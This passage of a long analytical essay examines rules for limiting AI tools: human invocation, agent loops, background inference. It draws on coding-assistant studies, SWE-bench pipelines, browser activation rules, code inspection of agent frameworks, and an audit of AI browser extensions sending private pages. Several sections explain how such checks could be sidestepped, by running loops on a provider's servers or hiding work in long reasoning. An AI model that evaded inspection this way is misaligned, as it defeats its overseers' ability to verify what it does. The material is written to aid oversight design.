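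Participants understood unrequested help faster, spending an average of 19.8 seconds interpreting each response in CodeGhost and 18.7 in Codellaborator, compared with 34.5 in PromptOnly. But they found it much more disruptive. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the disruption at 4.61 in CodeGhost and 3.78 in Codellaborator, compared with 1.56 in PromptOnly. The time taken to finish a task did not differ significantly between the three.

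A rough calculation suggests why the saving might disappear. In the study, the assistant intervened 398 times. Programmers engaged with 212 of these interventions, and 48 disrupted their work, which is about 4.4 useful interventions per disruption. If each useful one saved 15 seconds, the gain would be cancelled if each disruption lost the programmer more than about 65 seconds. Recovering from an interruption can take far longer than that. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026), which argues for more proactive assistants, cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes for bug fixes and 30 to 60 minutes for architecture and security work. The disruptions in the experiment can't all have been that severe, since the average task took less than 17 minutes.

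The assistant also misinterpreted what people were doing. It treated comments as instructions, but one participant wrote them only as notes to themselves. Some participants selected code only to focus on it. The designers had expected a long pause to be a good time to help, but participants said they were often thinking hard during pauses. Even PromptOnly occasionally started when someone was only documenting code. A system that infers requests from ordinary behaviour will make such mistakes, so an invocation should be an act with no other purpose.

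A field study with professionals gives the best evidence about timing. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, added unrequested suggestions about code quality to a commercial editor, and 15 developers used it for five days of their normal work. The reception depended on when the assistant appeared:

- After a commit, when a developer records a finished set of changes, they engaged with 52 per cent of 155 offers.
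- After an ambiguous request to the AI, they engaged with 46 per cent of 35.
- After they had declined an AI edit, they engaged with 31 per cent of 39 and dismissed 62 per cent.

Developers took 45.4 seconds on average to respond to a snippet in conversations the assistant had started, and 101.4 seconds in those they had started themselves. This doesn't show that unrequested help is easier to use, because people choose what to ask about and may well have brought their harder problems to the chat. Only 27 per cent of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable.

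The offer after a commit matters most for defining invocation. In an early version, the chat opened by itself, and developers found this intrusive. One said they would expect "some confirmation before running a new request". The later version showed a small pop-up, and the review started when the developer chose "Review Changes with AI". An ordinary program can detect a commit and show a button without calling a model, so a product can offer help at a good moment and still let the person decide whether to invoke the model.

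This removes part of the case against the constraint, because people who would not have thought to ask can still get a timely reminder that help is available. They lose only the help that a model would have to judge relevant before offering it, such as a warning about an error they had not noticed.

### What each release gave up

Copilot's first function lacked two of the four properties, and a later function had all four.

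| Release | What starts the work | Properties given up |
|---|---|---|
| Inline completion (preview 2021, general release 2022) | A pause in typing | Human invocation; no background inference |
| Chat (2023) | A typed question | None, in its simple question-and-answer form |
| Agent mode (February 2025) | A typed task | No autonomous loop |
| Coding agent (May 2025) | A task assigned to Copilot | No autonomous loop |
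| Automations and Agentic Workflows (October 2026) | An event, such as a new bug report | Human invocation; no autonomous loop; no background inference; in some set-ups, no implicit state change |

GitHub announced agent mode as a function that could review its own code, recognise errors and fix them. A programmer describes a feature, and the model edits files, reads the resulting errors and tries again while the programmer still sits at the editor.

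A user can assign the coding agent an issue (a bug report or a description of work to do) and leave while it works on GitHub's servers and opens a pull request, a proposed change for someone to review. This is not background inference as defined here, although GitHub described it as work in the background, because a person asked for the result and the request is still open. The coding agent works without close supervision, but close supervision is not one of the four properties.

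By October 2026, Copilot could work without an assigned task. *GitHub Copilot app, Universe releases* (GitHub, 2026) introduced projects in which a person describes a goal and Copilot runs "as many agents as the work needs". Projects can also contain automations, such as one that makes a promotional video whenever a feature is finished. As with the saved search, somebody gave the original instruction for the automation, but no one requests each run.

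GitHub Agentic Workflows, which became generally available on 28 October, does the same for the upkeep of software projects. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) describes how maintainers write instructions in plain English, which the tool turns into files for GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. Coding agents can then sort incoming issues, write tests and update documentation. By default, the agent has read-only access, and separate jobs with narrower permissions make the changes. These protections do not cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). The owner's configuration of a workflow therefore determines whether it can make changes that nobody confirmed.

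Another October release makes it harder to check whether a person invoked Copilot. GitHub (2026) began to let automated services send Copilot requests on behalf of an organisation, without a signed-in user's credentials. The usage records identify the app that made each request, and the organisation's owners can suspend that app. But an auditor who traces a model call to its origin may find only an app and no request from a person.

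The programmer's role has also changed since 2021, when the programmer wrote code and Copilot filled in lines. Now a programmer can spend the day answering agents' questions and reviewing their work. *GitHub Copilot app for Beginners* (Cinnamon, 2026) teaches new users to run several agents at once, and GitHub (2026) announced a November update to the editor VS Code that shows which agent sessions need attention first. Agents start 40 per cent of pull requests, according to *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026).

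This history fits Gwern's economic argument that agents would displace tools, though the older functions remain. A programmer can turn off automatic completion, ask simple questions in the chat and never start an agent. That person's log could meet all four conditions, even though the product as a whole meets none.

### How a web browser recognises a human act

Browser makers have had to solve a simpler version of the invocation problem. Web pages used to open pop-up advertisements as soon as they loaded. *Activation* (MacWright, 2022) explains that browser makers responded by restricting functions that could annoy or disrupt people, such as opening a window or saving a file. Under a rule called transient user activation, a page can use many of these functions only if the person has just interacted with it.

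Chrome for Developers' *Making user activation consistent across APIs* describes two yes-or-no records that the browser keeps for each window. A lasting record shows whether the person has ever interacted with the page, and a temporary one shows whether they did so recently. In Chrome's original design, "recently" meant about a second. Chrome now allows five seconds, according to Eric's *browser basics user gestures* (2020). Rousso's *increase transient activation duration to 5s* (2022) proposed the same limit for Safari's engine to match other browsers, and the engine's developers adopted it.

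When a page tries to open a window, the browser checks the temporary record. If the five seconds have passed, it blocks the window. Otherwise, the window opens and uses up the activation, so one click can't open several windows. MDN's *Transient activation* notes that an unused activation also expires. A click on the main page doesn't activate an advertisement embedded from another site. WebKit's *The User Activation API* explains that the person has to click inside the advertisement itself.

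Three parts of this design would suit an AI tool: the browser, rather than the page, checks that someone clicked; the permission expires; and using it once can exhaust it. An operating system could apply the same rule to model calls, so that a click on "Summarise" would permit one run and another run would need another click.

If an AI tool copied the rule exactly, however, inline completion would still be allowed. Almost any key press counts as activation, including a letter typed into a text box, and Copilot calls its model a fraction of a second after the last keystroke, well within the five seconds. Activation shows that a person is present and active, but not that they want the particular work the tool would do. An AI tool would need to tie the permission to a button or command that names the work and does nothing else.

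The time limit can also block work that someone requested. Eric calls the rule a weak protection that sometimes grants unwanted permission and sometimes blocks a legitimate action. If a page needs six seconds to prepare a document before opening it in a new window, the browser may block the window even though the user clicked "Open". A fixed sequence of three model calls could be blocked in the same way. For AI tools, the limit should apply to the start of a run, not its length.

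A deliberate click on even a well-designed button doesn't prove that the person understood what it would do. Someone who clicks "Improve this document" may expect a spelling check, while the program sends the whole document to another company and rewrites its argument. A developer could test for this by asking people, just before they click, what they expect to happen, and comparing their answers with the program's log.

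Copilot can now click and type in desktop programs, and it asks for the user's approval before it controls one. The user can choose to always allow a program (GitHub, 2026), and that approval lasts until they reset it. Asking every time would avoid such standing permissions, but people would probably start to approve without reading, which would make repeated confirmation less useful than it seems.

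The main difficulty is how much work a click can start. A click that opens a window has one small, predictable effect, whereas a click that starts a Copilot project can set several agents working for hours. If each activation covered only one model call, an agent that needed 50 calls would need 50 clicks, which would defeat its purpose. A better rule would let one click authorise a whole run, provided that the button shows the limit beforehand, for example "Review this commit: up to three model calls, no changes". The person would then know how much work they were authorising, but the loop condition would still have to apply separately, because a limit on calls does not rule out a loop.

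## Fixing software bugs without an agent loop

A program can make dozens of model calls without an agent loop, as long as no output determines whether another call follows. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested such a program, also called Agentless, on real software bugs to find out whether coding agents needed the freedom to choose their next step. The test gives a first idea of what would be lost by banning loops.

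### A fixed route from bug report to patch

The benchmark was SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from GitHub. For each problem, a program receives a written issue and the Python code it refers to, and must return a patch (a set of edits to that code). The problem counts as resolved if the edited code passes tests that the program has not seen. Xia and colleagues mainly used SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 problems.

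Agents of the time searched the code, opened files and ran commands, and chose each action after seeing the result of the last one. This could take 30 or 40 turns. Agentless always follows the same route:

1. The model reads the issue and a list of all the file names, and names the files most likely to need a change. A separate search looks for code that resembles the text of the issue. Agentless combines the two lists and keeps three files.
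2. The model sees only the headings of the classes and functions in those files and picks the relevant ones. It then reads these in full and names the exact places to edit. Agentless draws four versions of this last answer.
3. For each of the four versions, the model writes ten patches, 40 in total.
4. The model writes 40 small tests that should reproduce the bug. Agentless runs them on the unrepaired code, discards those that don't show the bug, and keeps the most common of the rest.
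5. Agentless runs the project's existing tests on every patch and keeps the patches that break the fewest. Of these, it keeps the ones that pass the new test, or all of them if none does. The patch that occurs most often wins.

If each sample counts as one call, this comes to about 88 calls to the language model: seven to find the place, 40 for patches, 40 for tests, and one to identify existing tests that a correct fix might change. A programmer can work out the number before the run starts. (A smaller model handles the similarity search. How much code it processes depends on which folders the language model has marked as irrelevant, but the search happens either way.)

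Agentless runs test code written by a model rather than only displaying text, so it needs an isolated computer even though it follows a fixed sequence of steps. *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2025) lists Agentless among LLM agents for software, although the paper states that Agentless has no autonomy.

### How it compared with the agents of 2024

Agentless resolved 96 of the 300 problems, or 32 per cent, at an average cost of $0.70 each. Xia and colleagues compared it with 26 agent-based programs. It beat every open-source one, while eight closed commercial products did better, the best of them with 43 per cent. Several programs used the same model, GPT-4o, which makes for a fairer comparison:

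| Program, all with GPT-4o | Problems resolved | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| MentatBot (closed agent) | 38.0% | Not published |
| Agentless (no loop) | 32.0% | $0.70 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 (agent) | 30.7% | Not published |
| Moatless (agent) | 24.7% | $0.14 |
| SWE-agent (agent) | 18.3% | $2.53 |

The gap between the best and worst agents here is much wider than the gap between Agentless and the best agent. With 2024 models, how well a scaffold was designed mattered more than whether it contained a loop.

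Much of the success of Agentless came from running tests. When it chose patches only by how often they occurred, it resolved 77 problems. Running the existing tests as well raised this to 81, and adding new tests raised it to 96. For 126 problems, at least one of the 40 patches was correct, so a better way of choosing could have resolved up to 30 more without any loop. For 213 problems, Agentless found a new test that seemed to reproduce the bug, but only 94 of these tests gave the right result after the researchers applied the developers' own fix.

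The closed agents did clearly better on issues that gave no clue to where the fault was. In those cases, an agent can work from one part of the code to the next, as the agent in the contract example followed clause 3 to the master agreement. A fixed route has only one chance to find the right files, and if it picks the wrong ones, all 40 patches edit the wrong place.

### Training a model on the fixed route

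In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 72 billion parameters to do the work of such a pipeline. The model learned to fix bugs, earning a reward when its patch passed the correct tests, and to write tests, earning a reward when its test failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code.

The researchers chose between patches by running each one against every test the model had written. A patch's score is the share of failing checks it fixes plus the share of passing checks it leaves intact. Suppose the tests contain 20 failing checks and 100 passing ones. A patch that fixes 15 and preserves 98 scores 0.75 + 0.98 = 1.73. A patch that fixes 18 but preserves only 80 scores 1.70, so it ranks lower despite fixing more.

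The team then fine-tuned the model on 5,016 recorded runs of an agent and tested it as an agent with up to 100 turns. The results are for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that human developers had checked:

| Model | Fixed route, 40 patches and 40 tests | Fixed route, one of each | Agent, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Dev | 60.4% | 48.0% | 48.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 50.8% | Not reported | 49.0% |

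The fixed route had 40 chances to write a good patch and the agent had only one, which may be why results without a loop seem no worse in these figures. When Yang and colleagues allowed more attempts, the agent wrote at least one correct patch for 74.0 per cent of the problems in ten attempts, while the fixed route needed 30 attempts to reach 73.8 per cent. Both figures assume that somebody can recognise the correct patch. The researchers used the benchmark's own tests to do this, but a user with a new bug has no such tests.

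One measurement comes closer to isolating the loop's effect, because it compares the same model on the same problems before and after the agent tested its work. Across three runs of the benchmark, 605 of the agent's first, untested fixes would have succeeded. After the agent had tested and revised its work, the number was 718, an increase of 19 per cent. This difference still doesn't measure the effect of the whole loop, because the agent had already chosen its own way through the code before the first fix, and because some of the later gain may come from writing tests, which Agentless also does.

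Kimi-Dev also shows how easily a model trained for a restricted product can become an agent. The original model needed about 400 million tokens of agent examples to reach its best single-attempt score (a token is a word or part of a word). After training on the fixed route, the model needed only about 8 million to reach the same score. This counts against Byrnes's hope that turning a question-answering system into an agent would be a serious obstacle. A ban on loops has to apply to the deployed product, because the model's skills carry over to use as an agent.

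### What agents can do now

Much stronger models have since changed what an agent loop can achieve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and estimated the best models' time horizon at around 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, with the time horizon doubling every four months.

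The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any model's exact horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis handles human completion times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

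A long horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can replace an employee for that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and well specified, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. Models are also weaker when success depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. METR still rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, whereas models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

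METR's results show what agents achieve with a loop, but not how much of it the same models would achieve without one. It is still reasonable to expect that a ban on loops would hinder longer tasks more. Bug fixing suits a fixed sequence because its steps are known in advance: find the fault, edit the code, run the tests. Few 20-hour jobs have steps that a programmer could write down beforehand. A person could cut such a job into half-hour pieces and make the decisions between them, but would have to make 40 requests and judge each result before making the next. Gwern's prediction that agents would displace tools is based on this extra work for the person.

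Isolating the effect of letting a model's output determine the next step would require one model, trained equally well for both ways of working, with the same computing budget and tests. The Agentless comparison uses the same model as some rivals but does not hold the budget constant. Kimi-Dev had extra training before it worked as an agent, and its single attempt as an agent was compared with 40 patches.

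Access to tests may matter more than either. Agentless can write 40 patches before testing any of them because a computer can then discard most of the bad ones. Nobody can run a test suite on 40 drafts of a condolence letter, and choosing the most common draft fails too because the drafts won't match word for word. The good results of fixed routes in programming are therefore weak evidence about work where a person has to judge the quality.

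### Five disputed loops

The Agentless code runs in a straight line, which makes it easy to classify. Other designs are harder.

Under the definition, token-by-token generation does not count as an autonomous loop. A language model produces one token at a time, and ordinary code adds each token to the text and runs the model again until the model produces a token that marks the end. Whether this cycle continues depends on the output, so if the definition counted it, every chatbot would contain an autonomous loop. Instead, a model call covers the whole output, and the loop condition applies only to what happens after that output is complete. This is a good place to draw the line because, between two tokens, no new information comes in from outside and nothing outside the model changes.

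Long hidden reasoning also qualifies for the same reason, provided it all happens within one output. But it can do some of what a loop does. During training, Kimi-Dev's outputs grew longer and its scores rose, and the long outputs contained analysis and self-correction. Yang and colleagues mention that a drawback of fixed routes is that the model's mistakes appear only inside these long stretches of reasoning, which makes them hard to monitor. Limiting the number of calls doesn't limit the reasoning within each one, so a developer who promises a bounded amount of work also needs to limit output length.

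A product that uses search can fail the condition even when the user sees a single reply. If the results go back to the model, which can then request another search, the product fails because new information has come in and the model's output determined what to fetch. A product passes if it always runs one search on the user's own words and then makes one model call. The definition is unclear when a model may request one search and the results go straight to the person. The model's output determines whether the search happens, which violates the condition, but nothing returns to the model, so there is no cycle.

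A pipeline that writes a patch, tests it, and retries until the tests pass is clearly an autonomous loop if the error messages go back to the model, because each output affects both whether there is another attempt and what that attempt contains. If every attempt starts afresh, the output affects only whether there is another. This version still fails the condition on the log, but it arguably falls outside the definition of an autonomous loop, which includes the phrase "whether and how". The stricter reading is easier to check but wastes computation. If each patch has a 30 per cent chance of passing, retrying until one passes takes 3.3 attempts on average, while Agentless always writes 40 patches, about twelve times as many.

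Finally, a person can copy each output and paste it back in as the next request. The product still passes, as the oracle with the obedient employee did, but a setup where a script does the pasting fails. A log that records only that text arrived can't distinguish the two cases, but a browser-style check for a real click or key press could. Whether the product itself keeps notes between rounds is a separate question about memory.

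### Finding a loop in the code

An inspector can often settle these questions by reading the scaffold. Here are three ways to ask for patches:

```
# A: always 40 calls
patches = [call_model(issue) for i in range(40)]

# B: at most 40 calls
for i in range(40):
    patch = call_model(issue)
    if passes_tests(patch): break

# C: no limit
patch = call_model(issue)
while not passes_tests(patch):
    patch = call_model(issue)
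```

Version A meets the loop condition. Version B has the same maximum but fails, because its `break` can end the run early depending on the quality of a patch. An inspector who only looked for a maximum would approve both. The inspector should find every line that calls the model and check whether anything computed from an earlier output determines if that line runs. No method can determine this for every possible program, but developers who want to pass an inspection can write their scaffolds plainly enough for this check to work.

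Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried a broader inspection on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. Three researchers read the code without running it and scored five attributes: the actions a system can take, the environment it works in, how it arranges its steps, when it consults a person, and what it records. For the arrangement of steps, they looked mainly at two settings that limit the number of rounds or automatic replies.

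| Level of autonomy | Limit in the code | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Lower: steps fixed in advance | One at most, or the function never runs | 2 |
| Middle: flexible but bounded | More than one | 5 |
| Higher: unbounded | None set | 3 |

This scale and the loop condition differ at the middle level. A bounded agent is less autonomous than an unbounded one, but like version B, it can still choose when to stop. An inspector also can't distinguish such an agent from a program that always runs exactly three rounds by looking only at the setting, and would have to read the surrounding code.

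The raters agreed fairly well about the arrangement of steps. It had the highest agreement score of the five attributes, 0.67 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The score for actions was only 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks. So it is easier to see loops in code than to judge the harm a program could do.

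A setting's name can suggest more human control than it guarantees. In AutoGen's "always" mode, an agent asks for human input after every step. But if the developer has also set up an automatic reply, the agent may carry on after a delay when nobody answers, without the human input that should break the loop. A person may also be talking to one agent while several others work underneath it without any human input. One application, Composio, had steps fixed in advance but never consulted a person, so a program without a loop isn't necessarily supervised.

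Code inspection fails more seriously when the loop runs on somebody else's computers. An application may contain a single line that sends a question to an AI company and displays the answer, so an inspector sees no loop. But the model may have searched the web, read the results and searched again a dozen times on the company's servers before answering. Cihon and colleagues met a mild form of this problem when they scored environments, because an application that looked confined could sometimes reach further through its calls to other systems.

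The definition of a model call is ambiguous here too. The application sent one request and received one output, but the company's servers would have logged a dozen of each. The loop condition has to apply to the server's log, or any developer could satisfy it by having another company run the loop.

An application's developer can reduce the problem by switching off the provider's tools in each request, if the provider allows it, and by asking for a record of every call behind an answer. Long delays and large bills are weaker signs of a loop, since a single call with a lot of hidden reasoning also produces them. The provider can also change what happens on its servers without any change to the application's code, so a product that passed inspection may later contain a loop. Running an open model such as Kimi-Dev on one's own computers avoids this, because an inspector can read all the code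 that calls the model instead of having to inspect the provider, as a closed model requires.

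## Browser assistants that run without being asked

When an inspector can't read the code on a company's servers, the next best check is to record what a product sends to those servers. Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, did this for popular AI assistants that run as Google Chrome extensions. Their preprint covers ten assistants, and the final version, published at the USENIX Security conference, omits one of them, Wiseone.

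### What an extension can see

These assistants are extensions, small programs that add functions to a browser. Each has a service worker, which runs in the background while the extension is active, and content scripts, which the extension inserts into every page the person opens. If someone asks for a summary of a page, the work goes roughly like this:

1. A content script copies the page. It may take only the text, or the whole DOM (document object model), which is the browser's full internal structure of the page, including parts that are not on the screen.
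2. The script passes the copy to the service worker, which sends it to the extension's developer.
3. The developer's server adds instructions and calls a language model, often one that belongs to another company, such as OpenAI.
4. The summary appears in a sidebar next to the page.

An extension's content script is present whether or not anyone asks for a summary. Chrome requires a click before a web page can open a new window, but it lets an extension with a content script read the page without one, so the developer's code determines whether the extension waits for a click.

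### Recording what leaves the browser

Web traffic is normally encrypted, so the researchers used mitmproxy, a program that sits between the browser and the internet. They made Chrome trust mitmproxy's security certificate so the program could decrypt each message, save a copy and pass the message on. They started every experiment with a fresh browser profile. Requests from a service worker carry a header that names the extension, so the researchers could separate them from the page's own traffic.

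The researchers tested each assistant on 20 websites, for 200 runs in all. Ten sites were public, such as CNN and Wikipedia, and ten held private material, such as a university health portal, Gmail and the US tax authority's site. On each page, a researcher asked the assistant for a summary and then for an answer to a question about the page.

In all ten cases, the model ran remotely rather than on the user's computer. Nine extensions sent requests through their developers' servers. The tenth, ChatGPT for Google, contacted OpenAI's site directly from the browser. The preprint calls this "client-side", although the model itself did not run in the browser.

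| Extension | Installs | What starts a response | Examples of data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sider | 4 million | A web search, automatically | Full HTML of a health record; chat identifiers to Google Analytics |
| Monica | 2 million | Mixed | Text of a health record; the user's Google results |
| ChatGPT for Google | 2 million | Mixed | Text of a health record |
| Merlin | 1 million | Mixed | Full HTML of a health record; form entries; questions to Google Analytics |
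| MaxAI | 800,000 | A request | Text of a health record; page addresses to Mixpanel |
| Perplexity | 500,000 | A request | The page's address |
| Harpa | 400,000 | A request | Full HTML of a health record; page addresses to Mixpanel |
| Wiseone | 90,000 | A request | Text of a health record |
| TinaMind | 50,000 | A request | Parts of pages; chat identifiers to Google |
| Copilot | 30,000 | A web search, automatically | Full HTML of pages; the whole chat history |

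(This Copilot has no connection with GitHub or Microsoft.) Five of the ten assistants could sometimes respond without a request, and they had about 83 per cent of the 10.9 million installs.

The unrequested responses followed searches. A person who types a query into Google has not asked Sider for an answer, so the model call breaks the same two conditions as Copilot's inline completion. The extensions were able to follow everything a person did in the browser, but Vekaria and colleagues found no sign in their recordings that any of the ten monitored scrolling, clicks or page visits while the person was not using the extension's functions.

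### Private pages after a click

The most alarming transfers happened after someone had asked for help. On the health portal, a researcher logged in, opened the record of a medical visit and asked for a summary. Vekaria told The Register that Sider, Merlin and Harpa took the full HTML, including the medical history, while Monica, ChatGPT for Google, MaxAI and Wiseone took the page's text. Merlin also collected what people had typed into forms, including a social security number on the tax authority's refund page.

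An assistant with all four properties could have done the same, because the researcher requested the work and the properties restrict writes but not reads. A remote model needs a page's text to summarise it, but it doesn't need the number in the form to summarise a tax page. A limit on reading would have to specify which parts of the page a request covers.

Two of the assistants had limits of this kind. Perplexity sent its server only the page's address, and the server fetched the page itself. Because the server wasn't logged in as the user, it never received the private version. This protects medical records well, but the assistant can't summarise them for a patient who wants that. Wiseone asked for the user's consent on each new website. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), UC Davis' news article about the research, suggests that developers could also block pages containing words such as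 "cancer" or "health". That filter would be crude, since it would block a newspaper article about cancer research and let through a bank statement.

The preprint calls the transfer of health records a clear violation of HIPAA, the US health privacy law. That claim is doubtful, because HIPAA binds healthcare providers, insurers and the firms that work for them, and generally doesn't apply to an extension a patient installs.

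Some assistants also sent data to companies that had no part in producing the answer. Merlin sent users' questions, word for word, to Google Analytics, which measures how people use websites and apps. Sider and Merlin sent it identifiers for the chat and the user. TinaMind sent similar identifiers to a different Google address, where Google's cookies could link them to a person's activity on other Google sites. Harpa and MaxAI sent page addresses and events such as "chat_ask" to Mixpanel, another analytics company. The preprint reports only that Mixpanel received events and identifiers, though the company also sells session replay, which reconstructs what a person did on the screen.

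### Testing for a stored profile

Recorded traffic shows that data reached a server, but not whether the server used it to profile the person. Vekaria and colleagues tested for profiling by questioning the assistants. They invented a rich man from southern California, born in 1989, who loved horses, and revealed his traits one at a time. One search began "I live in Beverly Hills" and asked about life there. The researcher then asked the assistant, "Do I live in Southern California?" and allowed only a yes or no answer.

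After covering all five traits (location, age, gender, wealth and interests), the researcher asked for three holiday activities. The researcher chose horses as an unusual interest because almost any assistant might suggest hiking. The researcher then repeated the questions in a new browser tab. A correct answer there suggests that the assistant has stored information, whereas in the old tab it may need only the earlier conversation.

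The researchers tested each assistant under four conditions: the traits were revealed through searches, through browsing alone, through browsing with summaries, or, as a control, not at all. They ran each condition three times and took the majority answer.

In the search version, eight of the ten assistants suggested an activity with horses in the same tab. ChatGPT for Google, Copilot, Monica and Sider still did so in a new tab, while Perplexity and TinaMind did so in neither. Browsing alone had much less effect. Only Merlin and MaxAI changed an answer about a trait from no in the control to yes, which fits the finding that the extensions mostly ignored people who weren't using them.

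The control runs weaken part of this result. In them, Monica and Sider said that the user was born in the 1980s and liked equestrian sports, and suggested horses for the holiday, although nobody had told them anything about the user. The preprint suggests they may have treated the questions themselves as information about the user. For these two assistants, the better evidence is location, gender and wealth, the traits for which the answer changed from no in the control to yes after the searches.

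In the artifact appendix to the final version, Vekaria and colleagues make a narrower claim, naming only Monica and Sider as using all five traits both in the original context and outside it. Reusing an account may also have caused errors. Some assistants required a Google account, so the researchers reused one and deleted its history between experiments, but they couldn't check whether the assistant's server had deleted its copy.

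### Replies and later audits

Harpa's Chrome Web Store page said "we do not collect or sell user data", although the extension took the contents of health records, student records and private messages. A Harpa spokesperson told Claburn that the extension sends information to the cloud by default, and that anyone who objects can run a language model on their own computer and connect Harpa to it. A technically skilled user could do this, but it doesn't explain the statement in the store. Perplexity, which the researchers considered the most private of the ten, had declared that it collected no data, even though its server received page addresses and questions.

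The results describe particular versions, such as Sider 4.35.0 and Merlin 7.3.2, and the developers may have changed their products since. BGR's *AI Web Browsers Are Spying On You* notes that two AI browsers, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, came out after the audit, and argues that the same concerns apply to them because they need the same page data.

Later studies examined related products. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) analysed the network traffic of the 20 most popular AI chatbots, where people share information most directly. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) examined 5,551 AI-themed extensions launched between January and mid-September 2025 and identified 154 previously unreported malicious ones, or about 3 per cent. Neither study repeated the original audit, so neither shows whether Merlin still collects form entries.

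### Recall and the silent network

Windows Recall does far more unrequested work than any of these extensions, but a traffic audit could miss all of it because the work happens on the computer. Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, Windows computers with a chip for running AI models. Recall takes a snapshot of the screen every few seconds. Models on the computer convert the text and images in each snapshot into vectors, lists of numbers that make it possible to search by meaning. A person can later type "red barn" to find a barn they once saw on a web page.

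The first version of Recall caused an outcry. According to ITPro's *Third time lucky?*, it left passwords, financial information and private keys in unsecured text files. Microsoft announced in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) that Recall would be off unless the owner turned it on. On 13 June, five days before the planned launch, Microsoft withdrew it from general release and limited it to volunteer testers.

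Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (September 2024) described a redesign of Recall. The tool now encrypts its snapshots, processes them in an isolated part of the computer's memory, and requires the owner to prove their identity before searching. An icon shows when Recall is saving snapshots, and the owner can pause it, exclude apps or websites, and delete snapshots. Microsoft released this opt-in version to all owners of Copilot+ PCs in April 2025.

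Recall's future is uncertain. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft’s Windows Recall still raises security* (2026) reports that fewer than 10 per cent of Windows 11 computers can run it. Windows Central's *You won* cites sources who said in January 2026 that Microsoft considered the current version a failure but wanted to develop the idea further. *Windows 11* (2026), a German news report from November, suggests that Microsoft now plans a wider release after some changes.

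If Recall works as Microsoft describes, no snapshot leaves the machine. Mitmproxy would then record nothing while the computer made thousands of model calls a day. The extensions and Recall together show where traffic analysis stops working:

| Event | What a traffic audit records | What else an inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| An extension answers a web search | The request, its time and its contents | A record of clicks, to confirm that nobody asked |
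| Recall indexes a snapshot | Nothing | Processor activity and files on the computer |
| A developer's server passes a page to another company | Only the transfer to the developer | The developer's server logs |
| A server analyses old chats overnight | Nothing | The same logs, or tests of later answers |

The first row is the strongest use of the method. An inspector could install an extension, leave the computer alone for an hour, and then perform ordinary actions that don't request AI work, with a second program recording every click and key press. Any model request without a matching human request would be a breach, and one breach is enough to fail the product. A recording with no breaches would show compliance only for the sites and hours tested. The inspector would also have to identify which messages lead to model calls, since an extension may contact its server just to check that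 the user is still logged in.

Local processing is not visible on the network, but it leaves evidence on the user's disk. In August 2025, The Register tested Recall's filter for sensitive information by looking at what Recall had saved. The filter left out card numbers and bank account numbers but kept a screen showing the bank balance, according to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*. Outsiders could not run this test on an extension developer's server.

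The archive that makes this inspection possible is also valuable to attackers. In April 2026, Alexander Hagenah, a security specialist in Zürich, published a tool that copies Recall's snapshots and their recognised text once the owner has logged in. The tool needs no administrator rights, and it doesn't have to break the encryption because it takes the data after Recall has decrypted it. Microsoft replied that this access was consistent with its intended protections. Storing the data on the computer keeps it off Microsoft's servers but protects it less well from other programs on the same machine.

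### Why let a model work in the background?

The simplest reason is speed. Suppose Recall takes a snapshot every five seconds for eight hours a day. That makes 5,760 snapshots a day and 172,800 in 30 days. If each takes half a second to analyse, a search that had to analyse the whole month first would take 24 hours. A search of an index that has already been built can take moments.

Background work can also find things that people didn't know they would need. Microsoft (2025) promotes Recall to people who "browsed a website but forgot to bookmark it". An assistant that waits for a request can't help them, because they would have had to ask while the page was still open. Search extensions have a weaker case for running unasked, since the person is at the keyboard and could press a button for an AI answer.

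Disabled people can have the greatest need for assistants that run without being asked. Someone who controls a computer with a single switch may need several seconds for each command, so a confirmation that slightly annoys others can make a product unusable. A person with memory loss may be unable to decide in advance what to save. Requiring a new request each time would remove much of the benefit for these users.

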